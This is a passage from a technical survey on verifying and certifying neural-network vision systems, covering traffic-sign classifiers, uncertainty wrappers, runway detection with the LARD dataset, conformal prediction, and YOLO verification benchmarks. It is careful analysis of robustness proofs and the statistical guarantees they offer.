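| 48 × 48, 512 neurons | 95.90% | 87.34% | 76.22% |
| 64 × 64, 128 neurons | 95.42% | 83.44% | 74.71% |

The network that is most accurate on German signs has an error rate of 3.55% on them, 11.83% on Belgian signs and 18.50% on Chinese signs. Accuracy on German signs is also a poor guide to which network will do best elsewhere. A developer with only German data would have chosen to give the second network's dense layer 512 neurons rather than 256, which improves its accuracy on German signs by 0.62 percentage points but lowers its accuracy on Chinese signs by 7.68 points.

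Some of the errors are understandable. Belgian signs for bicycle crossings and wild animals look quite different from the German ones. The network never recognised the Chinese sign for traffic signals and mistook it for the German "general caution" sign. It also read the Chinese 80 km/h limit as 30, 50 or 60. Even with German signs, it had trouble with the one that ends an 80 km/h limit, which it usually mistook for the sign that sets the limit, perhaps because the two look alike apart from the line across the number.

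These figures still overstate the network's accuracy on foreign signs, because Postovan and Erașcu removed every sign that had no German counterpart. That left 23 of the 62 Belgian classes (1,818 of 4,533 photographs) and 15 of the 58 Chinese classes (1,590 of 5,998 photographs). A network that can give only German names would misclassify all the removed photographs, so its accuracy on the full collections would be about 35% for Belgium and 22% for China. These are not estimates for real roads, where the mix of signs differs and some unfamiliar signs may not matter to the car, but they show how much a score can depend on which images the tester leaves out.

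Comparing 43 German classes with 15 Chinese ones is not entirely fair either, since those 15 may be harder or easier than average. But the drop is large, and at least some of it comes from differences in the signs. A safety case could therefore use the 96.45% only for a car that stays in Germany, and would need new evidence before the car crossed a border. The border is easy to write into the operational domain, but differences in camera, season or road type within Germany could also lower accuracy and are harder to spot in advance.

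### Uncertainty wrappers

Testing before release gives an average error rate, but a car also needs an estimate of how likely it is to have misread a particular sign. Michael Kläs and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering developed uncertainty wrappers to provide this estimate. A wrapper is a separate program that treats the classifier as a black box. It uses the conditions in which the camera took the image to estimate the probability that the classifier's output is wrong.

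Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, explain how to build such estimates. Developers choose factors that people can understand, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and measure each one, for example with a rain sensor. A decision tree then sorts images into groups with similar error rates. It might first separate wet conditions from dry ones, then split the wet images into day and night. Finally, the developers run the classifier on fresh labelled images, count the errors in each group and calculate an upper bound on the group's error rate at a chosen level of confidence.

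Suppose the group for dry daylight contains 1,000 independent images and no errors. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.003 on the error rate with 95% confidence. If the group for wet nights contains 100 images and 10 errors, the observed rate is 0.1 but the bound is about 0.16. When the car reads a sign on a wet night, the wrapper reports 0.16, and the car can slow down or wait for a better view. The guarantee applies to the group's average error rate, so a sign with an unusual sticker could be far more likely to cause an error than the wrapper reports.

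Sorting images into separate groups can also make the estimate jump. If the tree splits pedestrians at a distance of 15 metres, moving a pedestrian from 14.9 to 15.1 metres could change the reported probability sharply. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrian images. All five reduced the jumps, but they were harder to interpret and took more computation. Random forests, which average many trees, gave the most promising estimates.

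Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper to a series of images of the same sign. A car can combine its readings as it approaches, for example by majority vote, but it then needs an error probability for the combined answer. Suppose three readings agree and have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. Multiplying them gives 0.001, which is valid only if the errors are independent. They usually aren't, because a problem such as mud on the sign affects every image. Taking the lowest value, 0.05, tends to select whichever estimate is too optimistic. Taking the highest, 0.2, is safer but loses the benefit of seeing the sign three times.

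Their wrapper learns the combined probability from data instead. A second decision tree receives four facts about the series so far: the number of images, the number of different answers the classifier has given, the share of readings that agree with the current answer, and the total certainty of those agreeing readings.

Groß and colleagues tested this on the German signs, using 522 series for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. The original photographs have no weather records, so they digitally added nine kinds of defect, including rain, haze, backlight, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. They used German weather records and street locations to combine the defects realistically. They applied 28 different combinations to each calibration and test series and took a run of ten images from each. Combining readings over time made the classifier more accurate, and the extra facts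 about the series improved the error estimates.

The size of the experiment is again easy to overestimate, because its 10,976 short test series came from only 392 original ones, and the 28 weather versions of one approach are not independent tests. The calibration data have the same limitation, so a bound that counts every version as a separate test will be too tight. The estimates also depend on how closely computer-generated rain resembles real rain.

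A wrapper can also check whether the classifier is being used outside its intended scope. One of the developers' examples is a GPS check that the car is still in Germany. The check would flag the change to Belgian signs as soon as the car crossed the border, but without labelled Belgian images the wrapper couldn't estimate how much less reliable the classifier had become.

The amount of labelled data limits any such bound. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) uses a different method to calculate bounds on the probability of each class for ten German signs. After 1,000 training images, at most one sign had a bound good enough to trust, and that lower bound barely reached 50%. After 10,000 images, the classifier could confidently identify three of the ten signs. For at least one of the others, the bounds still showed that the classifier could not give a reliable probability,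 which is useful to know before a car acts on the output.

### SafeML: comparing new images with the training data

SafeML, which Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, collects recent inputs that the classifier has put in one class and compares them with the training images of that class. If the two sets differ too much, the system stops relying on the classifier. The method needs no measurements of rain or darkness. Aslansefat and colleagues later used the German signs to illustrate a version that hands doubtful cases to a person.

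The comparison uses cumulative distributions, which give the share of values below each level. Suppose a pixel is darker than 0.5 in 40% of the training images of an 80 km/h sign, but in 75% of the last 100 images that the classifier labelled "80". The gap at that level is 0.35. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, one of several measures that SafeML can use, is the largest such gap at any level. If the 100 images were independent and the training set was large, chance would produce a distance above about 0.14 only one time in twenty. A distance of 0.35 would therefore be strong evidence that something had changed.

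A large SafeML distance would not show that the classifier's labels were wrong. The new images may just be darker, and the classifier may still label dark signs correctly. A wrapper gives a bound on the probability of error, whereas SafeML's distance can be converted into an error probability only if developers use labelled data to find out how the two are related. SafeML also needs a batch of images, so it is better suited to detecting a gradual change in conditions than a single misread sign. If the batch consists of 100 pictures of the same sign, they will resemble each other much more than 100 independent images would, which could cause a false alarm.

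### Objects on a runway

Aircraft makers face a similar recognition problem in taxiing, when pilots must watch for obstacles while managing the aircraft and the flight plan. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, studied a prototype network from Airbus that could help. Its images come from videos that Airbus recorded on 400 flights over two years. Each image is greyscale, centred on an object and reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and chooses between aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative", meaning no object. Unlike the German sign classifiers, it can therefore reject an empty patch of runway, but a separate step still has to choose the patch.

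The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3%. Elboher and colleagues then used the verifier Marabou to check how far three kinds of change could go before the answer changed. Noise may alter every pixel separately by up to ε. A brightness change adds the same number b to every pixel. A contrast change moves each pixel value x towards or away from a fixed grey level μ:

x′ = μ + c(x − μ), with μ = 0.2585.

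With c = 1 the image stays as it is, and with c = 0.5 every difference from the grey level halves.

Elboher and colleagues put the brightness and contrast formulas into an extra layer at the front of the network, so the input to Marabou had only one varying number, b or c, instead of 1,024 pixels. They could also infer about 60% of the answers without running the verifier, because a network that is robust to a large change is robust to every smaller change of the same kind, and a counterexample for a small change also counts for every larger one.

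| Largest change | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, c between 0.9 and 1.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, c between 0.5 and 1.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Brightness, 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise, 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

The contrast rows cover all 1,145 correctly classified images. The other rows cover 1,097, because the analysis of the remaining 48 did not finish within the limit of 80 hours per image.

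Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. Part of this result was inevitable, because adding 0.1 to every pixel is one of the changes that noise of 0.1 allows, so any network that is robust to the noise is also robust to the brightness change. The size of the difference is still informative. At 0.1, the network is provably robust to brightness changes for 98% of the images in the analysis and to noise for about 1%.

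They find this somewhat reassuring, since light on an airfield is unpredictable, while engineers can reduce some camera noise by other means. The proofs for brightness and contrast concern changes that happen outdoors, which makes them more useful to a safety case than most proofs about digits. But they cover only uniform changes, and real light rarely changes evenly. A shadow may darken half an aircraft, and a low sun can wash out one side of the picture. The brightness formula also doesn't cap values at white, so it includes some images that no camera could record.

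As with the digits, random camera noise is very unlikely to produce such a counterexample, so the noise result is less alarming than it looks. The network's errors on unaltered images are a more serious weakness. It misclassified 197 of the 1,342 test images, and the robustness study left those out. If they are included, at most about 83% of the test images were both classified correctly and robust to a brightness change of 0.1. That figure counts as robust all 48 images for which the check ran out of time. The developers did not intend to use this network in a product. The study also counts every change of class equally, although mistaking a person for a vehicle is probably less dangerous than mistaking a person for empty runway.

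### Certifying a runway sign classifier

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues (2023) started with the rules that aircraft software has to satisfy and asked whether a neural network that finds and reads airport signs could comply. The main software standard, DO-178C, assigns software a level from A to E according to how serious a failure would be. Level D, for failures with minor effects, has 26 objectives, and level C, for failures with major effects, has 62.

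Some of the extra objectives at level C suit neural networks poorly. They require developers to trace the source code to detailed requirements and to run tests that execute every statement in it, a kind of testing that Borg and colleagues considered unsuitable for networks. Level D omits these objectives, so developers can largely treat the software as a closed box and show that it meets its high-level requirements. This is possible for a network if those requirements state what it must recognise and how often. Dmitriev and colleagues had argued for level D in earlier work.

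To reach level C, the research case study used two dissimilar networks instead of trying to satisfy all the extra objectives for a single network. Aviation guidelines allow two independent components to support a function at a higher level than either could alone, because a fault in one should not cause the whole function to fail. The study also added procedures for managing the training and test data. It examined how a system could comply and did not result in an approved product.

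The argument assumes that the two networks fail independently, an assumption that also caused problems in Doran and Reif's experiment with digits. Fog or glare could hide a sign from both networks. Suppose each network misses 10% of signs, the rate per image that Pai derived as acceptable for runway signs. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same sign 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.60, the level researchers found among diverse driving networks, both would miss it 6.4% of the time. Comparing the networks' outputs would not reveal these shared misses.

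## Locating one object, from digits to runways

The sign and runway classifiers relied on a separate step to find each object and crop the image around it. In the simplest version of that step, every image contains exactly one object, and the network outputs four numbers, the coordinates of a box around the object.

Aircraft makers are interested in this task because a camera could help an aircraft land. In a common design, one network draws a box around the runway, a second finds features inside the box, such as the runway's four corners, and a geometric calculation uses those features to work out the aircraft's position. If the box is badly wrong, the later steps have little chance of being right. Airbus (2026) lists several demonstrator projects that use such technology, including DragonFly, which began in November 2020.

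Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, developed a two-stage method for proving that small changes to an image cannot make the predicted bounding box too inaccurate. They tested it on handwritten digits and runways. A later version appeared at a 2025 avionics conference as *VerifIoU*. Rossetti (2026) summarises that version in a blog post, also titled *VerifIoU*, and describes the same method.

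### When a box counts as stable

In symbols, the IoU of a predicted box b and the true box g is

IoU(b, g) = area(b ∩ g) / (area(b) + area(g) − area(b ∩ g)),

where b ∩ g is the region the boxes share. The subtraction keeps the shared region from counting twice. If the boxes have areas of 6 and 9 and share an area of 1, the IoU is 1/14, or about 0.07. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0.

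Cohen and colleagues call a network stable around an image x if its box remains good enough under every allowed change:

the minimum of IoU(f(x′), g) over all allowed x′ is at least t.

Here f(x′) is the box the network outputs for the altered image x′, and the threshold t is usually 0.5. The definition compares each box with the true box rather than with the network's original output, so the box for the unaltered image must also meet the threshold.

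The definition assumes that the true box doesn't move. That is reasonable for noise, brightness and contrast, but Rossetti points out that rotating or shifting the image moves the object too. A proof for such changes would have to move the true box along with the image.

### Bounding the coordinates, then the overlap

The first stage uses an existing verifier. It calculates an interval for each of the four coordinates by bound propagation, and each interval contains every value that an allowed change could produce. The second stage calculates the lowest possible IoU for any box whose coordinates lie within those intervals.

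Suppose the true box has opposite corners at (0, 0) and (10, 10), and the first stage shows that each predicted coordinate is within 1 of its true value. The predicted box then measures between 8 by 8 and 12 by 12, so its area is between 64 and 144. The area it shares with the true box is between 64 and 100.

The naive approach puts these ranges into the IoU formula one operation at a time. The lowest possible overlap is 64, and the highest possible union is 100 + 144 − 64 = 180, which gives a lower bound of 64/180, or 0.36. No real box has an IoU this low, because the overlap is 64 only when the predicted box is at its smallest, while the area is 144 only when it is at its largest. The naive upper bound is 100/64 = 1.56, although IoU can never exceed 1.

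Cohen and colleagues found the exact minimum IoU by looking at how it depends on each coordinate. If the other three stay fixed, moving one coordinate away from its true value never raises the IoU, so the lowest IoU occurs when every coordinate is at one end of its interval, which leaves 16 boxes to check. In the example, the largest box has an IoU of 100/144 = 0.69, a 10 by 10 box shifted diagonally by 1 has 81/119 = 0.68, and the smallest box has 64/100 = 0.64, the lowest of the 16. With a threshold of 0.5, the exact method proves stability and the naive one doesn't.

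The published formula for the naive bound adds the shared area in the denominator instead of subtracting it. This is probably a misprint, because it would make the upper bound in the example 0.44, even though the predicted box could match the true one perfectly. If the code had the same mistake, the comparison between the two methods would be unfair to the naive one.

Only the second stage is exact. The intervals from the first stage are usually too wide and ignore how the coordinates are related, so a low bound doesn't show that some altered image would produce a bad box.

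### Digits on a black canvas, runways near Reykjavík

For the digit test, Cohen and colleagues placed 28 by 28 pixel MNIST images at random positions on a black 90 by 90 pixel canvas. The true box is the outline of the original image, including its blank margin, so it is always the same size. They checked 40 images from the training set, spread evenly over the ten digits. The network has two convolutional layers and one hidden dense layer.

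The runway test used 40 computer-generated colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, all showing Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather from about 600 to 2,000 metres away. The network has three convolutional layers and two hidden dense layers. Both networks output only the four coordinates.

The table shows the share of boxes that Cohen and colleagues proved stable at a threshold of 0.5. For the first stage, they used CROWN, the linear bound propagation method that α,β-CROWN builds on. They could not prove any box stable when they used plain intervals in that stage instead.

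| Largest change per pixel | Digits, naive | Digits, exact | Runways, naive | Runways, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.0002 | 97.4% | 100% | – | – |
| Noise, 0.0004 | 0% | 66.6% | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise, 0.0006 | 0% | 7.7% | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise, 0.0008 | – | – | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness, 0.001 | 17.9% | 92.3% | – | – |
| Brightness, 0.004 | – | – | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness, 0.008 | – | – | 11.1% | 66.7% |

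At a noise level of 0.0004, the exact calculation raises the share of proved boxes from none to two thirds for digits, and from a quarter to nearly all for runways. It takes far less time than the first stage.

However, the changes are tiny. On a brightness scale with 256 levels, 0.0004 is about a tenth of one level. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so the original is the only such image the proof covers. Even the highest noise level in the study, 0.002, is about half a level. The brightness results for runways are slightly more useful, since a change of 0.004 is one full level and 0.008 is two. The proofs for specially trained digit classifiers at radius 0.1 cover changes 250 times as large as 0.0004.

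The two percentages at noise 0.0004 also don't show that runways are easier to locate than digits. Cohen and colleagues expected runways to be harder, because their boxes vary in size. The networks differ in design and training, which affects both how much their outputs actually change and how loose the calculated bounds are. The accuracy of the original boxes also matters, since a box that starts with an IoU of 0.6 can fail after a much smaller shift than one that starts at 0.95. A fair comparison would need at least the same network design and training method for both tasks, and boxes of similar size and initial accuracy.

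The samples are also small. The noise percentages correspond to 26 of 39 digit boxes and 35 of 36 runway boxes, so a few of the 40 images in each set seem to be missing, perhaps because their boxes were already poor. The runway percentages for contrast, which are not in the table, fit a total of 97 boxes, which doesn't match the stated design. The runway images cover only one airport, so even 36 successes out of 36 would be weak evidence about other runways.

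### Distant runways

Cohen and colleagues also tested the network along a landing approach, allowing brightness to change by up to 0.002, or half a grey level. Close to the runway, the change had little effect on the lower bound on the IoU. Far away, the bound fell to 0.34, and they concluded that the network was unstable at that distance.

Box size probably explains much of this. If a square box has sides of length s and each edge may be off by up to e, the worst IoU is (1 − 2e/s)², which is above 0.5 only if e is less than about 15% of s. The true runway boxes range from 70 to 706 pixels, presumably in area, since the images are only 256 pixels wide. Square boxes of those areas would have sides of about 8 to 27 pixels. To keep the worst IoU above 0.5, each edge could be off by nearly 4 pixels on the largest box but only 1.2 on the smallest.

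The 0.34 figure is a lower bound, so it means the proof failed, not that someone found an image with such a bad box. It also conflicts with the same paper's finding that 100% of boxes are stable under this brightness change. That count presumably excluded the distant image.

Cohen and colleagues suggest either training the network to be provable or adding a separate safety mechanism for distant runways. They don't specify how far away the box has to be stable or at what threshold, which must come from the design of the landing system. In another study, the next network in the chain, which finds key points on the runway, tolerated far less noise, so a stable box alone would not make the whole system stable.

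### Standard detectors

Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, describe networks that output four coordinates as toy models because they lack the structure of a real detector. Such networks can still be large. The published layer sizes give the runway network about 17 million weights, more than the 11 million in the largest detector that Brückner and colleagues verified.

A standard detector starts with a large set of preset boxes, called anchors. For each anchor, it predicts how to shift and resize the box and gives a confidence score that the box contains an object. If there is only one object, the system can keep the box with the highest score. With several objects, it has to remove duplicate boxes, which makes verification harder.

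An allowed change to the image can alter which box scores highest, so IoUCert checks every box that could score highest. If one box can score between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could have the top score, so both have to pass the IoU test.

IoUCert also avoids a loss of precision in how Cohen and colleagues handle coordinates. Suppose a detector always predicts a 10 by 10 box, but its centre may be off by 1 in each direction. Converting this into corner coordinates gives the same intervals as in the earlier example, so the exact method again returns 0.64. That is the IoU of an 8 by 8 box, which this detector never produces. Its worst box is shifted diagonally and has an IoU of 0.68. IoUCert keeps track of the centre and size, and finds the lowest IoU by checking at most 169 candidate boxes.

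Brückner and colleagues tested two detectors, each on 50 runway images that it handled correctly before any change. For SSD, they proved 40 of the 50 boxes robust to brightness changes of up to 0.1 and showed that the other 10 were not. For a small version of YOLOv3, they proved all 50 robust. A change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, more than ten times the largest brightness change in the table. In one case where a proof was impossible, an altered image reduced the IoU from 0.89 to 0.11.

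The better IoU bounds did not cause this progress. Brückner and colleagues got similar results when they built the older bounds into their own program, because the new bounds are tighter but take longer to calculate. Their program also uses branch and bound, and the networks, training and image sizes were different too.

With this approach, verifying SSD at a brightness change of 0.1 took an average of 12 minutes per image, even though the images measured only 128 by 128 pixels. Brückner and colleagues also replaced one type of layer in both detectors to make them easier to verify, which slightly reduced SSD's precision. Their main results cover brightness, contrast and motion blur, but not noise that varies from pixel to pixel, which was the hardest of the three changes studied for the Airbus runway classifier.

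Some results for very large changes are hard to interpret. Raising the brightness by 1.0 should turn a photograph completely white, yet 12 of the 50 YOLOv3 boxes were still proved robust at that level. Either the test lets pixel values go beyond white, or the network places some boxes where runways usually are, regardless of what the image shows.

### The LARD runway images

The runway images in these experiments come from LARD, a public dataset that Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) created because they knew of no open collection of runway images taken from the front of an aircraft. Most of the images come from Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite data. Someone marks the four corners of a runway once, and a program calculates where they appear in each image, so adding more images of the same runway requires no extra manual labelling.

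The dataset has an unusually precise operational domain. The aircraft must be between about 150 metres and 5.6 kilometres from its aiming point on the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within 4 degrees of the centreline. The domain also limits how far the aircraft may tilt or turn. The runway must be fully visible in clear daylight, with standard stripes at its near end, and the aircraft must be approaching only one runway.

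The training set contains 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways, at airports not in the training set, and 103 real images of 38 runways. The real images are frames from landing videos, which Ducoffe and colleagues labelled by hand. The test images add up to 2,324, which is 9 more than the stated total of 2,315.

The real images are the only direct test of whether a detector trained on synthetic views works on camera images. Even if a detector got all 103 right, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 3% by the 3/n rule. The rule also requires independent images, but several of these show the same runway.

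*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger version, with around 110,000 synthetic images from 260 airports. The original covered only approaches to a single runway, but airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. The new images come from five sources, including Google Earth, Bing Maps and the flight simulator X-Plane. They still show only good weather, partly because some of the sources cannot produce anything else.

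They used the five sources to test how well detectors work when the look of the images changes. A detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. One trained only on Google Earth did better on the other sources, and training on all five gave the best average result. If a detector can fail when only the rendering software changes, a good score on synthetic images is weak evidence of how it will perform on images from a real camera. Training on several sources probably helps, but it cannot replace testing on real images.

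Another experiment used a detector trained to find only runways within the operational domain, defined by permitted approach angles and distances. The detector still boxed 4,632 of the 8,178 runways slightly outside that domain (57%). Strict scoring counts these boxes as errors, although each contains a real runway, so Bougacha and colleagues added a score that does not penalise them. The correct output depends on the aircraft's position as well as the image, so a safety case would have to specify what the detector should do near the domain's limits.

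### Widening boxes with conformal prediction

An IoU above 0.5 may not be enough for landing. In the worked example, the 8 by 8 box has an IoU of 0.64 but cuts off all four corners of the true box. A network that then looks for the runway's corners in the cropped image may not find them.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) counts a detection as robust only if the predicted box contains the whole true box and also has a high enough IoU with it. Containment alone is not sufficient, because a box around the entire image always contains the runway.

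To make the boxes large enough, they used conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on labelled data and widens its new predictions accordingly. The labelled images, called the calibration set, must not be in the training data. For each calibration image, the method measures how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one on each of the four sides.

Suppose an engineer wants the widened box to contain the true one at least 70% of the time, which allows a failure rate α of 0.3. The method divides this equally between the four sides, so each side may fall short in at most 7.5% of cases. With 99 calibration boxes, the engineer sorts the 99 errors on the left side from smallest to largest and takes the 93rd. If it is 12 pixels, every new box gets 12 extra pixels on the left. The same procedure sets the margins for the other sides. The result is the guarantee

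P(the true box lies inside the widened box) ≥ 1 − α.

Any kind of detector works, and it doesn't need retraining. But the guarantee holds only if new images are statistically like the calibration images, as if someone had shuffled them all together and picked the new ones at random.

Zouzou and colleagues applied this to two small YOLO detectors trained on LARD, with a target of 70%. They tried a fixed margin in pixels and a margin proportional to box size. The table shows mean average precision as a percentage, first with the usual IoU requirement and then also requiring the box to contain the whole runway.

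| Detector and margin | Runway fully inside the box | Usual precision score | Score requiring containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, none | – | 96.88 | 0.77 |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.06% | 92.67 | 56.86 |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.88% | 96.17 | 55.84 |
| YOLOv6, none | – | 98.13 | 1.31 |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.73% | 95.09 | 55.75 |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.93% | 96.71 | 52.71 |

Without widening, both detectors do almost perfectly on the usual score but very poorly on the stricter one, because a good detector's edges fall slightly inside the true edges about as often as slightly outside them. If the four edges erred independently, all four would fall outside only one time in 16.

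The stricter score also makes the detectors look worse than they are. It combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of runways that the detector finds. With one box and one runway per image, the two shares are about equal, and the score is roughly the square of either. A score of 0.77% therefore suggests that about 9% of the original boxes contained the whole runway, and the score of 56.86% after widening fits the measured share of 77%.

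All four widened versions exceeded the 70% target because dividing the permitted failures among the four sides assumes the worst case, in which each side fails on different images. In practice, a poor box often falls short on several sides at once, so fewer images fail. The average margin per side was between 7 and 12 pixels.

Fixed margins reduced the usual score more than proportional ones did, probably because they enlarge small boxes by a greater proportion. Adding 10 pixels to every side of a perfect 200-pixel square still leaves an IoU of 0.83, but the same margin lowers the IoU of a 25-pixel square to 0.31, which counts as a miss. Distant runways are difficult here too, because their boxes are small.

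### A rate and a proof

A 70% target is far too low for landing an aircraft, because it allows up to three boxes in ten to cut off part of the runway. An engineer can set a higher target, but the amount of calibration data limits how high. With this method, a failure rate of α requires at least 4/α − 1 calibration boxes, or 3,999 for one failure in a thousand. According to their September 2025 slides, Zouzou and colleagues used 80% of the LARD test set, about 1,850 images, for calibration. With that much data, the method cannot guarantee a failure rate below about 0.2%, however good the detector is.

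According to the slides, calibration uses only boxes that already match a runway well enough, so the guarantee does not cover runways that the detector misses. The slides also state that the images must be independent, but LARD's synthetic test set has about 28 images of each runway. A random split would cause the same problem as with the series of traffic-sign photographs, and the measured 74% to 77% might then not apply to a new airport. Fewer than one in twenty of the test images are real, so the result is very limited evidence of performance with real cameras.

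A stability proof for one image requires no assumptions about other images, but it does require the true box, so engineers can produce it only for labelled images, before the flight. Conformal prediction can widen a box on a new image during an approach, when nobody has labelled the runway. Its guarantee is a success rate over many images, not that a particular box is right. If close and distant images were equally common, the widened boxes could contain the runway in 95% of close images and 45% of distant ones and still average 70%.

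Widening can also be part of a proof. In the worked example, every predicted edge is within 1 of the true edge. If the system moves each predicted edge outward by 1, the resulting box always contains the true box. The largest possible box is then 14 by 14, with an IoU of 100/196, or 0.51. Both requirements hold for every allowed change to that image, though the IoU only just passes the threshold.

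## Detecting many objects: small and full-size YOLO networks

A road traffic detector has to report each car, person and sign in an image once, however many there are, whereas the runway networks were designed for images containing exactly one object. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of networks widely used for this task. One version identified objects for the simulated underwater vehicle that Dong and colleagues studied.

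### From candidate boxes to final detections

A neural network has a fixed number of outputs, but the number of objects varies from image to image. YOLO networks therefore output a very large, fixed number of boxes, and a separate step deletes most of them.

The network divides the image into a grid of cells and proposes several candidate boxes in each cell. For each candidate it outputs the centre, width and height, a confidence score for whether the box contains an object, and a probability for each class of object. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, count 25,200 candidates for an image of 640 by 640 pixels, three in each cell of an 80 by 80 grid, a 40 by 40 grid and a 20 by 20 grid. Most candidates cover background, and many of the others cover the same few objects.

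Non-maximum suppression (NMS) is the step that deletes boxes. It first discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.25. It then keeps the highest-scoring remaining box and deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it is at least a second threshold, such as 0.45. It repeats this with the next-highest remaining box until it has kept or deleted every box.

A small change in score can make NMS delete the more accurate box. Suppose the true box measures 10 by 10 units, and the network proposes two boxes of the same size and class. Box A is 1 unit too far to the right, and box B is 4 units too far.

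| Box | IoU with the true box | Score on the original image | Score on a slightly altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90/110 = 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| B | 60/140 = 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The IoU between A and B is 70/130, or 0.54, so NMS keeps only the one with the higher score. On the original image it keeps A, and a tester who requires an IoU of 0.5 counts the object as detected. On the altered image it keeps B, and the object counts as missed, even though neither box has moved and the network still proposes A with a high score.

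NMS can also lose an object without any change to the image. If two pedestrians are close together and their true boxes have an IoU of 0.54, NMS keeps only one box even when the network has detected both people perfectly. Raising the second threshold to 0.6 would keep both boxes, but would also keep more duplicate boxes around single objects.

A verifier therefore has to bound the position of each box tightly and also determine which boxes could outscore which others anywhere in the allowed region.

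### The reduced YOLO benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team created a much smaller detector for VNN-COMP by replacing YOLOv2's backbone, the layers that extract features from the image, with a far smaller network. They also trained the detector on deliberately altered images to make it more robust.

The small YOLO network takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers, compared with about 1.2 million for an image of 640 by 640. Its grid has 13 by 13 cells, so each cell covers 4 by 4 pixels. With five candidates per cell, the network proposes 845 boxes. It outputs 25 numbers for each box. Four are for position and size and one is for confidence, which leaves 20 for the classes.

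The property holds if, for every altered image, at least one of the 845 boxes still reports the object with enough confidence. A counterexample is therefore an altered image for which every box fails. A verifier can prove the property by finding a single box that never fails, but the property can also hold when one box succeeds on some altered images and another box succeeds on the rest.

This is much less than a driver would want from a detector. The property allows any number of false detections and, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, sets no limit on how far the box may move, so a box that slides halfway off the object could still satisfy it. It also applies to the network's raw output, before NMS, so in the example with boxes A and B it would hold for both images even though the final output is missing the object in one of them.

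In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 instances, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each, and PyRAT proved 50. No tool found a counterexample. The average time limit was five minutes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, proved only eight instances, so the benchmark requires more advanced methods.

The success rate is probably high largely because of the robust training and the lenient property. All 72 instances also use the same network, whose size is unclear. The competition's overview table lists 22,000 to 37 million weights, but the same row lists 1 to 308 inputs, which can't be right for an image with 8,112 values. A database systems benchmark has the same input range, so someone may have copied the figures from the wrong row.

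### A traffic-sign detector and a full-size input

Detectors are fairly new to the competition. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that none of that year's ten scored benchmarks was a detector. A year later, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) listed three in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, all in the extended track, which was for benchmarks that fewer than half of the entrants voted to include. The three were CCTSDB, Collins Aerospace and the reduced YOLO network, which had moved to the regular track by 2026.

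CCTSDB takes its name from a collection of Chinese traffic-sign images. Its networks have about 100,000 weights, and only two of their inputs can vary. Ladner and colleagues had not obtained a description of the benchmark, so it is unclear what these inputs represent. They could, for example, set the position of a sticker on an otherwise fixed image.

Proofs are much easier with only two free inputs, because a verifier can halve the range of each input ten times and check the resulting squares, about a million of them, one by one. Halving the range of each of the reduced YOLO network's 8,112 inputs just once would produce more than 10^2400 pieces.

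The other benchmark comes from Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment. Its network has 1.8 million weights and 1.2 million inputs, which is consistent with a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. The benchmark has only six instances, with an average time limit of one hour.

| Benchmark | Inputs that can vary | Instances | Most proofs by one verifier | Most counterexamples by one verifier |
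|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced YOLO | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| CCTSDB | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Four verifiers settled all 39 CCTSDB instances in 2026, so the benchmark can no longer show which of them is best. Four also settled all six Collins Aerospace instances, and a fifth, NNV, settled two. From these totals alone, a reader might conclude that a network with 1.2 million inputs is easier to verify than one with 8,112.

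The difference is that every Collins Aerospace property was false. To find a counterexample, a program only has to run the network many times and adjust the image after each run, which is feasible even for a large network. A proof requires bounds on all the neurons. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation on a YOLO network with a 640 by 640 image may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory. The graphics processor most entrants used has 24 gigabytes. If one of the six properties had been true, the verifiers might well have failed to prove it.

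### Replacing the worst case with random noise

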